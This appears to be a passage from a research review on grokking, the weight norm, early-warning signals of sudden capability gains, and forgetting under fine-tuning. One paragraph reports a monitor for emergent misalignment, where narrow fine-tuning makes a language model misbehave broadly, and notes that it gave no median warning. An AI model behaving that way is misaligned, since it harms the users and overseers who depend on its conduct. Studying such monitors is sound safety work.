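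Rescaling the norm once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times its free-training value, had almost no effect on grokking time. When training then continued normally, the optimizer brought the norm back, and the grokking time stayed within about 15% of the control. Only a sustained change matters, so finding no effect from a single rescaling doesn't show that the norm is irrelevant.

Holding the norm low could also be a stronger form of regularization. Below the free-training norm, the clamped networks grokked no faster than freely trained networks with stronger weight decay that grokked at the same norm, so Truong and colleagues don't claim a separate effect there. Their claim that no amount of weight decay can reproduce the long delays above the free-training norm is too strong, because they compared only weight decays of 1 or more. In their free-training results, a weight decay of 0.3 gave a norm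 of 63 at grokking, the same norm as a clamp setting of 1.15.

Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that the norm affects when this network groks. It is also evidence that a network can generalize without its norm falling, since the clamp cancels the shrinking effect of weight decay at every step. Circuit efficiency could explain why these networks still grok. When the norm is fixed, a network can lower its loss only by producing larger outputs with the same norm, which favours the more efficient circuit. Truong and colleagues didn't measure efficiency, so this explanation is still a guess.

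### Normalization, attention and a different task

The effect largely disappeared in a one-layer attention model with LayerNorm, a normalization layer common in transformers. The total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% with the amount of training data. Only the norm of the final output weights, which come after the last normalization layer, stayed consistent, varying by 3–5%. Holding any one group of weights at a higher norm delayed grokking by a factor of two at most. This is expected, because normalization cancels the scale of the weights before it. Most of the evidence that the norm controls grokking comes from networks without such layers, including those of Nanda and colleagues, so we can infer little from it about language models that use them.

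Without LayerNorm, the same attention model again followed an exponential law, but with an exponent of about 15.5. A 10% rise in the norm then makes grokking 4.7 times slower, compared with 2.1 times in the two-layer network. Median times over 16 seeds rose from 718 steps at ρ = 0.85 to 73,966 at ρ = 1.15. The form of the law carried over to a second architecture, but anyone using it would have to measure the exponent again.

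Truong and colleagues also tried sparse parity, in which the answer depends on whether the number of 1s among a few hidden input bits is odd or even. The norm at grokking again depended on weight decay and hardly on the learning rate, but this time it also changed with the amount of data. Holding the norm high delayed grokking by the same amount as weakening weight decay. They suggest that sparse parity has many solutions with different norms, while modular addition has essentially one.

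### Grokking without a falling norm

Several studies conclude that the weight norm doesn't cause grokking. Most of them show that grokking can occur without a falling L2 norm, which is consistent with the finding that the norm affects when grokking occurs in some networks.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, trained one-layer transformers on addition and subtraction modulo 107. These networks learned partly from the output probabilities of a teacher, a network that had already grokked the same operation modulo 113. They generalized without weight decay while their norm rose continuously, so the norm doesn't always have to fall. Some did so with only 20% of the data, which was never enough for networks without a teacher. But the teacher provides information that isn't in the training labels, and without it, a network with no weight decay didn't grok in 15,000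 steps. The result therefore gives little evidence about what controls the delay before generalization when a network trains without a teacher.

The MNIST network of Prakash and Martin is a cleaner counterexample, since it grokked with a rising norm, no weight decay and no teacher.

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with other penalties. One penalized the L1 norm, which favours weights of exactly zero, and another penalized the sum of each weight matrix's singular values, which favours simpler matrices. A small network trained on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97 grokked with either penalty. With the L1 penalty, the network's L2 norm rose as it generalized.

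They also prove, under certain conditions, that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the strength of the penalty, for any penalty that favours a solution that generalizes. Liu and colleagues' formula depends on weight decay in the same way. On this view, the L2 norm matters when weight decay pushes the network towards the generalizing solution, and some other quantity matters when something else pushes it there.

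Weight decay can also push towards the wrong solution. Notsawo and colleagues studied the linear problem of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few measurements. Training with an L1 penalty recovered the list after a long delay. With weight decay alone, the norm fell and the test error dropped abruptly, but training never recovered the correct list.

Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking with an L1 penalty at strengths of 1, 10 or 100, which appears to conflict with Notsawo and colleagues' results. Notsawo and colleagues' theory requires a small penalty, because a large one can stop a network from fitting the training data. The penalty strength may therefore explain the difference, but the architectures also differed, and neither study tested this explanation directly.

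### The same norm with different results

Another objection is that the norm can look the same in runs that generalize differently. Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024), in *Deep Grokking*, trained networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers on MNIST, with starting weights eight times the usual size. At each depth, they compared two runs with different amounts of training data. The runs generalized at different times and in different ways, but their norm curves largely overlapped. Their feature rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a layer's activations fill, did differ.

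This is good evidence that we can't tell from the norm alone when a network generalizes. It is weaker evidence against the norm being a cause of generalization, because the amount of data differed between the runs. Liu and colleagues say that more data widens the range of norms at which a network generalizes, so two runs with the same norm but different amounts of data may behave differently.

Fan and colleagues suggest feature rank as a more promising indicator, but its relationship to test accuracy isn't consistent. With little data, test accuracy rose as the rank fell. With more data, a 12-layer network improved in two stages, and the rank rose during the first and fell during the second, so a measurement taken too early could be misleading. They compared the curves by eye and don't report how many seeds they used.

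Truong and colleagues describe two more results of this kind. Gouki Minegishi and colleagues found that a sparse subnetwork generalized faster than a dense network with the same norm. In 2026, Manir and Rupa found, with one seed per configuration, that networks with two different activation functions grokked at the same norm, although one took 6.9 times as long. The norm isn't the only thing that determines when a network groks.

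### Norm or effective learning rate

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) presents the most direct challenge. It argues that what matters is the effective learning rate, which for optimizers like Adam is the learning rate divided by the weight norm. A smaller norm might therefore speed up grokking only because it raises the effective learning rate.

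Lyle and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention block on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 117, for a million steps, over a range of learning rates and weight decays. They either let the weight norm change freely or regularly reset it to its starting value. Without LayerNorm, the networks with a reset norm generalized quickly and consistently across seeds. The others needed strong weight decay to do the same, and the learning rate affected them more than weight decay did. Lyle and colleagues attribute these results to the effective learning rate rather than to the norm on its own.

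Part of this agrees with the clamp experiments. Liu and colleagues also found that holding the norm near its starting value leads to early generalization. Lyle and colleagues didn't hold the norm at several levels, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of the learning rate.

Truong and colleagues varied both the norm and the learning rate, and their results don't fit an explanation based only on the ratio of learning rate to norm. A network with its norm held at 1.30 and a learning rate of 0.008 has an effective learning rate about five times that of a network held at 0.85 with a learning rate of 0.001. The first should therefore grok sooner, but it took 16,893 steps, compared with 1,492 for the second. In a network without normalization, the norm also sets the scale of the outputs, and that seems to matter more here.

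The effective learning rate may still be the better explanation in other networks. The ratio fully captures the effect of the norm only when rescaling the weights leaves the outputs unchanged, as is roughly true with normalization layers. But even there it isn't sufficient. When Lyle and colleagues added LayerNorm, the networks with a reset norm failed to generalize at all. They think LayerNorm made the inputs to the attention heads too large, so each head put nearly all its attention on a few positions and became hard to train. Applying weight decay to LayerNorm's scale parameters solved the problem. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 could then trigger grokking even after several hundred thousand steps, but raising it to 0.001 could not.

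The remaining disagreement is therefore about how the norm acts, and the answer probably depends on the architecture. The obvious way to resolve it would be to vary the held norm and the learning rate together in otherwise identical networks with and without normalization, but no study here does this.

### What the network learns and when

Circuit analysis is much better than the weight norm at showing what a network has learned. A norm of 55 doesn't indicate whether a network adds using rotations or has memorized its training examples. Nanda and colleagues found a version of the rotation algorithm in every network that generalized after training with weight decay, across several seeds, moduli and amounts of data.

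The weight norm is better at explaining when a network groks than what solution it learns, at least for modular addition in networks without normalization. This division isn't perfect, because too small a norm can apparently stop the solution from forming, and a different regularizer can change the solution. For example, some networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout generalized without the usual sparse set of frequencies in their embeddings. Truong and colleagues found that these frequencies emerge while the norm is falling, but they didn't manipulate the circuit, so they can't say whether one causes the other.

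The clamped networks most clearly separate the roles of the weight norm and circuit analysis. Their norm stays constant while test accuracy climbs past 90%, so the change must be in how the weights are arranged, which only circuit analysis can describe. But the value at which the norm is clamped changes the waiting time by a factor of 19, which the description of the circuit does not predict.

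## Forecasting sudden gains in capability

A signal that fires only as a run improves can rank runs perfectly and still leave no time to prepare. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor with this problem. The monitor is meant to detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow data makes a language model misbehave much more broadly. In 24 runs, the monitor fired and the misbehaviour passed the danger level. The alarm came before that point in 4 runs, after it in 4 and at the same step in 16, so the median lead time was zero.

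### Class separation and the weight norm

Golwala compared two grokking alarms on eight runs of a small transformer learning multiplication modulo 97. One used ILDR, the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them, and fired when the ratio reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. The other fired when the weight norm fell below 75% of its value at step 3,000. Golwala counted a network as having grokked when its test accuracy first passed 95%.

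In all eight runs, the ILDR alarm came before grokking, by 950 steps on average, and the norm alarm came after it, by 450 steps on average. But the norm alarm's timing matched the order in which the runs grokked slightly better. The rank correlation between the alarm step and the grokking step, calculated from Golwala's results, was 0.92 for the norm and 0.89 for ILDR.

The weight norm signaled late partly because of its threshold, which Golwala chose in a preliminary test on one seed. A threshold of 90% would have produced a signal earlier, perhaps early enough to be useful. It might also have caused more false alarms, but Golwala reports no false-alarm rate for either signal.

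ILDR also has an advantage over the norm because it uses held-out examples with their correct labels. The same data are enough to calculate test accuracy, so the natural baseline is the first visible rise in test accuracy. In a separate experiment with five seeds, 200 steps after the ILDR alarm, test accuracy was already between 7% and 99%, compared with about 1% by chance. Someone watching test accuracy would have noticed the improvement at nearly the same time.

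The lead times also depended heavily on the task and the share of pairs used for training, although these results come from single runs. ILDR fired 3,400 steps before grokking with 20% of the pairs for training, but 500 steps after it with 40%. On S5, the task of combining two rearrangements of five objects, the network grokked at step 20,200. ILDR fired 14,800 steps earlier and the norm 12,600 steps earlier, so the norm doesn't always lag behind grokking. The gap between ILDR and the norm was therefore 2,200 steps. Golwala puts the gap between ILDR and the other signals at about 7,000 steps, but this seems to mistake the other signals' lead times for the steps at which they fired.

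### Spectral entropy and pooled checkpoints

Spectral entropy needs no held-out labels. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, three of whom also worked on the norm-clamping experiments, calculate it from activations rather than weights:

1. Run the network on 512 training examples and record the 128 activations just before the output layer.
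2. Find the main directions in which these activations vary, and the share pₖ of the total variance along each one.
3. Calculate H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log 128.

H is 1 when the variance is equal in all directions and 0 when it lies along a single direction. Variance spread evenly over 16 of the 128 directions would give an H of 4/7, or about 0.57.

Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with ten seeds. The networks grokked after 14,360 steps on average, and H fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at grokking. They report that H crossed 0.609 before grokking in every run. This can't be right, because H at grokking ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, and since H falls steadily, a run that grokked at 0.654 hadn't yet crossed 0.609. Their average lead time of 1,020 steps comes from a different alarm, which fires when H drops by more than 0.05 over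 five checks. That alarm preceded grokking in all ten runs on modular addition, but in only five of ten on S5.

They also compared seven predictors of the number of steps left until grokking, using 1,436 checkpoints from the ten runs:

| Predictor | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Distance of H from 0.609 | 0.507 |
| H | 0.379 |
| Weight norm | 0.074 |
| Inverse of the weight norm | 0.074 |
| Training error | −0.074 |
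| Rate of change of H | −0.119 |
| Rate of change of the norm | −0.164 |

Entropy clearly predicts better than the norm here, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The best predictor subtracts 0.609 from the entropy. The second best uses the same entropy without the subtraction, and its correlation with the remaining time is nearly identical (0.733, compared with 0.735). Subtracting 0.609 builds in information about where these runs end up. A fair comparison would give the norm similar information, for example by using its distance from its average value at grokking.

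A bigger problem is that the checkpoints aren't independent. All the checkpoints from one run share the same outcome, the step at which that run grokked, so the 1,436 checkpoints provide only ten outcomes. The time left until grokking also shrinks by a fixed amount from each checkpoint to the next, so anything that rises or falls steadily during training will correlate with it.

Truong and colleagues didn't test the obvious baseline, the number of steps already taken. They list the grokking steps for five replication runs: 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500. With evenly spaced checkpoints, a straight line based on elapsed steps alone would have an R-squared of about 0.12 across these runs. Removing the slowest run would raise it to 0.89, so a single run can greatly change the result, however many checkpoints each run supplies.

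The reported error and warning time make the forecasts for held-out seeds sound better than they are. At the last checkpoint before grokking, the forecasts were off by 3.2% of the grokking time on average, or about 460 steps for a typical run. Predicting that the network would grok at the next checkpoint would have been more accurate. The claimed warning of 12,370 steps counts from the first forecast within 20% of the true step, but nobody can tell which forecast that is until the run is over. Always guessing step 14,360 would be within 20% from the start for any run that groks between roughly steps 12,000 and 17,900.

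Entropy can also fall without grokking, which is effectively a false alarm. In a fully connected network trained on addition modulo 41, H fell from 0.76 to 0.15 while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

Some evidence suggests that entropy affects when grokking occurs. When Truong and colleagues mixed a little of another example's activations into each example during training, entropy fell more slowly and grokking came 5,020 steps later. The delay was 8,304 steps when they also kept the norm on its usual path. But half the training loss came from the mixed activations, so the intervention changed the task as well as the entropy.

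### False alarms and built-in lead times

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* shows how much a good overall score can hide. Its alarm tracks the probabilities a transformer gives to the correct answers on 100 training examples. It fits a simple linear rule to their recent changes, and fires when the rule fits much worse than usual. The AUC was about 0.93 for separating five runs that grokked from twelve that didn't. An AUC averages over all thresholds, though, and anyone using the alarm has to pick one:

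| Error needed to fire | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

The middle row shows the recommended setting, which caught none of the runs that grokked in another group of seeds. The weight norm remained a strong indicator of whether a run would grok, and the study's alarm is proposed only for locating when grokking happens.

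A long lead time can also come from a warning signal that appears early in every run. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures how much the order of training batches affects a network's weights. Two copies of the network start from the same weights. One trains on batch A and then batch B, and the other trains on B and then A. The distance between their resulting weights, adjusted for the size of the updates, is larger where the loss surface is more curved.

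On SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, this signal rose before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. The lead time grew with the grokking time as a power law, with an R-squared of 0.99. Most of this relationship follows from how lead time is defined, as the grokking step minus the alarm step. The alarm always fired between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere from step 1,700 to 115,000, so an alarm set to go off at step 1,000 in every run would produce a similar law.

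The alarm also doesn't necessarily help with timing. When Xu trained networks to track how deeply brackets nest, the alarm fired at step 200 for all three seeds at one learning rate, but the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature rose 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked. The alarm requires only a tenfold rise and a minimum absolute value, so false alarms are a concern.

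### How fast the norm falls

The starting value of the weight norm may matter less than how it changes during training. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained fully connected networks on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97 with 384 combinations of settings. In 14 runs with a clear delay, the norm at memorization had a rank correlation of 0.06 with the grokking step. With so few runs, even a true correlation of 0.5 could easily have been missed.

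Kataria reports that networks whose weight norm fell faster grokked sooner, but gives no coefficient. The norm at grokking was typically 42% of its value at memorization. If every network had to shrink to about the same fraction, a faster average fall would by definition mean earlier grokking, which could partly explain the result. A useful forecast would have to measure the rate early in the delay between memorization and grokking, then use it to predict how much of the delay remains.

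The training settings, which are known before training starts, are a stronger baseline. Across 297 runs that grokked, width, training set size, learning rate and weight decay accounted for 73% of the variance in the logarithm of the grokking time. Doubling the training data made grokking about four times faster, while doubling the width made it 1.2 times faster. Any internal signal tested across different settings should have to improve on this baseline.

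### When an intervention breaks the alarm

Howe tested alarms meant to predict grokking on 466 grokking runs, some with interventions that changed the grokking time by up to a hundredfold. Howe set the alarm thresholds using ordinary runs, allowing false alarms in at most 5% of the runs that never generalized. The weight norm predicted grokking well on ordinary MNIST runs. But some interventions held the norm at values where ordinary networks never generalize. The networks in those runs still grokked, and the weight norm alarm's median lead time fell to zero.

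A forecaster that combined several signals failed in the same way. On new seeds without interventions, it gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay. But it avoided false alarms partly by checking the norm, which the interventions had disrupted. An alarm based only on the content of the network's representations still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, though it tended to raise false alarms when a network developed similar structure without generalizing.

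In the best solution, Howe combined the representation alarm with a range of weight norms in which earlier experiments had shown that generalization was possible. The combined alarm gave 12,400 steps of warning under the interventions and missed no runs. However, the range came from companion studies that used the same kinds of intervention, so it may not work as well for a new kind.

Testing on fresh runs also ruled out a spectral measure that needed no labels. The measure had given 34,200 steps of warning in earlier runs, but it raised false alarms in the new ones because it responded mostly to the intervention rather than to the coming improvement.

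### An early attention head as a forecast

Training settings can't distinguish runs that differ only in their random seed. Howe's 30 small transformers, which differed only in seed, learned an artificial language in which the next word depends on the current one and some passages repeat. Copying a repeated passage requires the two-head circuit described earlier, whose first head records the previous word.

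Howe counted induction as having emerged when copying lowered the loss by at least 2 nats at two checks in a row. A 2-nat drop makes the correct words about 7.4 times as probable. The alarm fired when the previous-word score of a head in the first layer reached 0.10. It only tied with the training loss at ranking the runs (rho = 0.977), but it fired 975 steps before induction emerged, compared with 50 for the loss. Howe gave the loss an unfair advantage by choosing its best threshold with hindsight, yet it still fired 25 steps late in at least one run. Early improvements in copying had no relationship with when induction emerged (−0.03).

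Howe then used 15 of the runs to turn the alarm into a forecast with a margin of error. The resulting intervals were 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 other runs. All 30 events fell within 1,750 steps of each other, so a forecaster who ignored the head could have been just as reliable with an interval about six times as wide.

The same rule, fixed in advance, was right in all 10 runs of a wider model with less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. It failed when Howe changed the speed of training. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the event. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant 84% of the way to the event, so multiplying the alarm step by 1.19 gives a better forecast. In a final test at a new learning rate, this version was right in all five runs, but its intervals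 were much wider. For example, an alarm at step 5,000 would give a forecast of between steps 5,550 and 6,800 for the event.

### Blocked runs and the trap language

The alarm did not go off in the 15 blocked runs, in which Howe had made induction impossible. But the ten runs without repetition were an easy test, because the next word depended only on the current one. Looking at the previous word did not help the network predict the next, so the early head never formed.

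Howe then designed a trap language in which the previous word also helps predict the next one, so the early head is useful even if the network can't learn induction. The alarm fired in all ten blocked runs. The head was part of the induction circuit, but its presence no longer meant that the rest of the circuit would form.

Requiring a second sign fixed this. The combined rule fires only when the early head is present and the model has begun to improve at copying. It raised no false alarms in ten blocked runs in each language. In ten trap-language runs where induction could form, it ranked the emergence times perfectly and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Ten blocked runs is still a small sample, because a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would raise no false alarms in ten runs about one time in nine.

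Applying this to other abilities would require knowing which circuit comes first, and Howe points out that this is unknown for most abilities of concern. Developers of the largest models also usually have only one run to study and no blocked runs to compare it with.

### Patterns in the loss curve

Some warnings of sudden gains use only numbers already recorded during training. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, estimate the dimension of a time series of such numbers. They treat each stretch of 20 consecutive values as a point, then measure how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie on a curve, and quadruples it if they lie on a surface.

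They used this to warn of loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss, in transformers learning addition modulo 97. Each warning had to come within the 500 updates before a spike. These are some of the results on held-out runs:

| Signal from the loss | Spikes caught | False alarms per 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension estimate | 22 of 23 | 2.44 |
| Roughness | 23 of 23 | 2.44 |
| Lowest recent loss | 23 of 23 | 2.34 |

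Roughness is the typical size of the step-to-step changes relative to the overall variation. Both simple signals did at least as well as the dimension estimate, and the lowest recent loss takes almost no calculation.

The dimension estimate also seemed to identify grokking. In 24 of 26 versions of the method, the dimension estimated from the weight norm dipped more deeply in every grokking run than in any control run. After Karlov and Kravatskiy removed the linear trend from the norm, none of the 26 versions separated the runs this way. The dip therefore seems to have reflected the norm's steady drift, which is visible without estimating a dimension.

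The estimate worked better for choosing among image encoders trained without labels. The encoder with the highest gradient-norm estimate was on average 0.41 percentage points less accurate than the best available, compared with 0.75 points for the next-best method.

### Loss and emergent abilities in larger models

The loss has been better at predicting which abilities a language model has than the exact step at which it gains them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. On 12 tasks, models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well, whatever their size or amount of training data. Compute is a less direct predictor, because models trained with the same compute can end up with different losses.

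On four harder benchmarks, including the MMLU exam questions and the GSM8K maths problems, the models performed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. This suggests an ability that seems to depend on model size may depend instead on reaching a certain loss. The evidence for the threshold comes mainly from three long training runs, because the 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues trained separately stayed close to chance on these tasks.

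Researchers also have to find the threshold using a model that has already crossed it. They can then forecast when a similar model will reach the same loss. But Du and colleagues kept the training text, architecture and tokenizer fixed, and the threshold may not be 2.2 if any of these changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes later proposed explanations for the threshold, including competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits.

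*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that had to recall earlier sequences. One recall ability appeared at nearly the same loss in models of different sizes, except that the smallest model gained it at a slightly higher loss in one version of the task.

Predicting how well a model will perform after further training is easier than predicting how much it will improve, because its final performance includes what it could already do. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tested signals available before post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. For two base models, these signals captured 54% and 58% of the explainable variance in final accuracy on individual problems, but only 30% and 24% of the explainable variance in the gains.

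Howe compared the loss with the early attention head as warnings of induction, using public checkpoints of five Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. After about 1.1 billion tokens of training, the early head had formed but the models could barely copy. By the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, induction had appeared. The head gave an earlier warning than the best loss threshold in four of the five models, though the loss also gave some warning.

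These checkpoints can't show whether the head predicts differences between runs, because all five versions gained induction at the same token count. They shared a batch size and context length, which largely determine when induction appears, according to 2025 work by Tatsuya Aoyama and Ethan Wilcox. The head also appeared before induction in two generations of OLMo, another family of open models, but those checkpoints are too far apart to measure the gap precisely. In OLMo-2, the checkpoint at 1 billion tokens had the head but not induction, and the next checkpoint compared, at 21 billion, had induction.

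## Predicting what a model does after fine-tuning and on unfamiliar inputs

Fine-tuning can remove abilities as well as add them, and how much a model forgets depends heavily on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning (RL), it generates its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL caused much less forgetting than SFT at the same accuracy on the new task. They then looked for one quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods.

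### Measuring the change in outputs

Their best predictor was the KL divergence between the old and new output probabilities:

KL(old ‖ new) = Σ p_old(y) × ln(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

The sum covers every possible output y, and Shenfeld and colleagues average the result over inputs from the new task.

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. If a fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If a second fine-tuned model gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is about 1.61. All three models have 100% accuracy because both answers are correct, but the second fine-tuned model has moved much further from the original than the first.

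The direction of the KL divergence matters. KL(new ‖ old) would be 0.37 for the first model and could not exceed 0.69 in this example. KL(old ‖ new) grows without limit as the new model's probability of giving an answer the old one often gave approaches zero.

### Outputs against weights and activations

Training large models hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so the main comparison used a three-layer network. The network first learned to recognize clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, using 500 images for each task. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, and for an odd digit, any odd label did. Shenfeld and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. In one version of SFT, every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit the label 1. RL rewarded any correct label.

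They fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each candidate measure:

| Measure of change | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Outputs, KL(old ‖ new) | 0.96 |
| Outputs, KL(new ‖ old) | 0.93 |
| Outputs, total variation | 0.80 |
| Outputs, L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Weights, L1 norm | 0.34 |
| Weights, L2 norm weighted by importance | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |
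| Activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |

The weight and activation measures predicted forgetting far less well than KL divergence did. Some networks forgot little although their weights had moved a long way, and others forgot a lot after a small change. The importance-weighted norm did worse even though it used data from the old task, which KL divergence doesn't need.

The L2 distance between outputs did no better than the weight measures, so comparing outputs isn't enough by itself. One likely reason is that L2 distance, unlike KL divergence, doesn't depend on the ratio of two probabilities. A fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 changes that ratio a hundredfold but hardly affects the L2 distance.

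The comparison has about 500 data points per method, but these come from only 60 combinations of training settings. Most of the points are checkpoints from the same runs, so the fit looks somewhat more precise than it is.

Shenfeld and colleagues also ruled out the popular explanation that RL changes only a few weights. In their experiments, few weights changed because the number format was too coarse to record small updates. With a more precise format, RL changed weights throughout the network and performed just as well.

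The best evidence that KL divergence does more than correlate with forgetting comes from changing the training labels. For each digit, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct label probabilities closest to the original model's outputs. SFT on labels drawn from these probabilities caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on labels produced by an RL-trained network matched RL. Forgetting therefore depended on which of the many correct solutions the network learned, not on the training method itself. They say they can't yet explain why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

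### Weaker results in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower R-squared in language models, 0.71, to noise in their estimates. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across 18 fine-tuned models. They produced these models by training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion to follow instructions, answer exam questions and solve arithmetic puzzles, using RL, SFT on a larger model's answers, and SFT on the model's own correct answers.

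Pooling the tasks makes the relationship look weaker than it is. The correlations calculated from the same figures for each task separately are 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90. KL divergence reached 1,255 on the arithmetic puzzles but only 48 on the exam questions, although the worst forgetting was similar, so KL divergences from different tasks aren't comparable.

However, these higher correlations mostly reflect the difference between RL and SFT. The RL models lost at most 1.6 percentage points on other tasks, while the SFT models lost between 3.0 and 34.6. In the six cases where the same model learned the same task with both kinds of SFT, the version with the larger KL divergence forgot more only twice. Knowing whether a model was trained with RL would have predicted forgetting nearly as well as measuring its outputs.

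*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested whether KL divergence tracks forgetting in models that were learning new facts from documents. Across two models, two sets of documents and two existing abilities, the correlations between KL divergence and forgetting ranged from −0.55 to 0.54. Each correlation is based on only six fine-tuned models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant. These results don't support the relationship, but they are too weak to refute it.

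There is also a theoretical reason for it to fail sometimes. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting that depends on KL divergence measured on the *old* task:

loss of reward on the old task ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

Here B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum answer length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and D is the average KL divergence per token. Keeping outputs stable on the new task protects old abilities only if the new inputs are similar enough to the old ones. The limit is also loose. With rewards from 0 to 1 and 100-token answers, an average divergence of 0.01 allows a loss of 0.71.

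### Simple predictors of what a model forgets

Padmanabhan and colleagues found that test scores alone can predict which abilities a model will lose during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did the most damage to the abilities that had improved most during post-training. For example, post-training raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on instruction following from 57% to 81%, and fine-tuning on synthetic news stories then lowered it to 66%. The model's score on a reasoning test, which post-training had hardly affected, stayed around 40%.

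Across seven tests, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83, 0.98, 0.94 and 0.56 for the four models. Both quantities include the score before fine-tuning, so an error in that score would make them look related, but gains of 20 points or more are too large for such an error to be the main explanation. Gains were large on tests of instruction following, maths and coding and small on the others, so the correlations are weak evidence about differences within each of these two groups.

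Parameter count is a much poorer predictor of forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off between learning and forgetting in SFT models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. In *CFA* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, a 4-billion-parameter model learned a navigation task with RL and lost only 1.2% on its worst-affected benchmark, while a smaller version lost 40.5% and a larger one up to 22.6%. But the same 4-billion-parameter model lost between 25.0% and 38.9% when it learned two other tasks.

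### Do representations and circuits add anything?

Changes in a model's representations can predict forgetting when the size of the weight change does not. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It recommends ranking fine-tuning runs by how much the representations of a few hundred images change in the first epoch. Its measure, CKA, compares how similar the images' representations are to one another before and after fine-tuning. Among runs with nearly equal accuracy on a dataset of textures, the one with the smallest weight change retained 23.0% of an old ability, although 86.2% was attainable.

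A difference in measures may explain why this seems to conflict with the poor results for activations in the small digit network. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far the activations had moved there, while CKA ignores movement that leaves the relationships between examples intact. A measure closely related to CKA also separated RL from SFT in their own language models. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, where 1 means no change.

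In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation of forgetting in the model's circuits. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL). They then searched for attention heads whose activations, when copied from one chemistry question to another, changed the model's answer to match the first question. In the original model, this circuit contained 297 heads, or 51.6% of the total. The circuit kept 52% of these heads after SFT and 68% after RL.

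The RL model also forgot less, even though its outputs had a *larger* KL divergence from the original model's. In this case, circuit overlap put the two models in the right order and KL divergence put them in the wrong one. That would be a clear advantage if it held up, but there are several reasons for doubt:

- The study compares one SFT model with one RL model, so a measure unrelated to forgetting would have an even chance of ordering them correctly.
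- Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL divergence on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one.
- The RL model started from the SFT model, so the comparison is really between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL.
- The circuit answers chemistry questions, which was the new task. Its survival says little directly about the circuits behind the old abilities.

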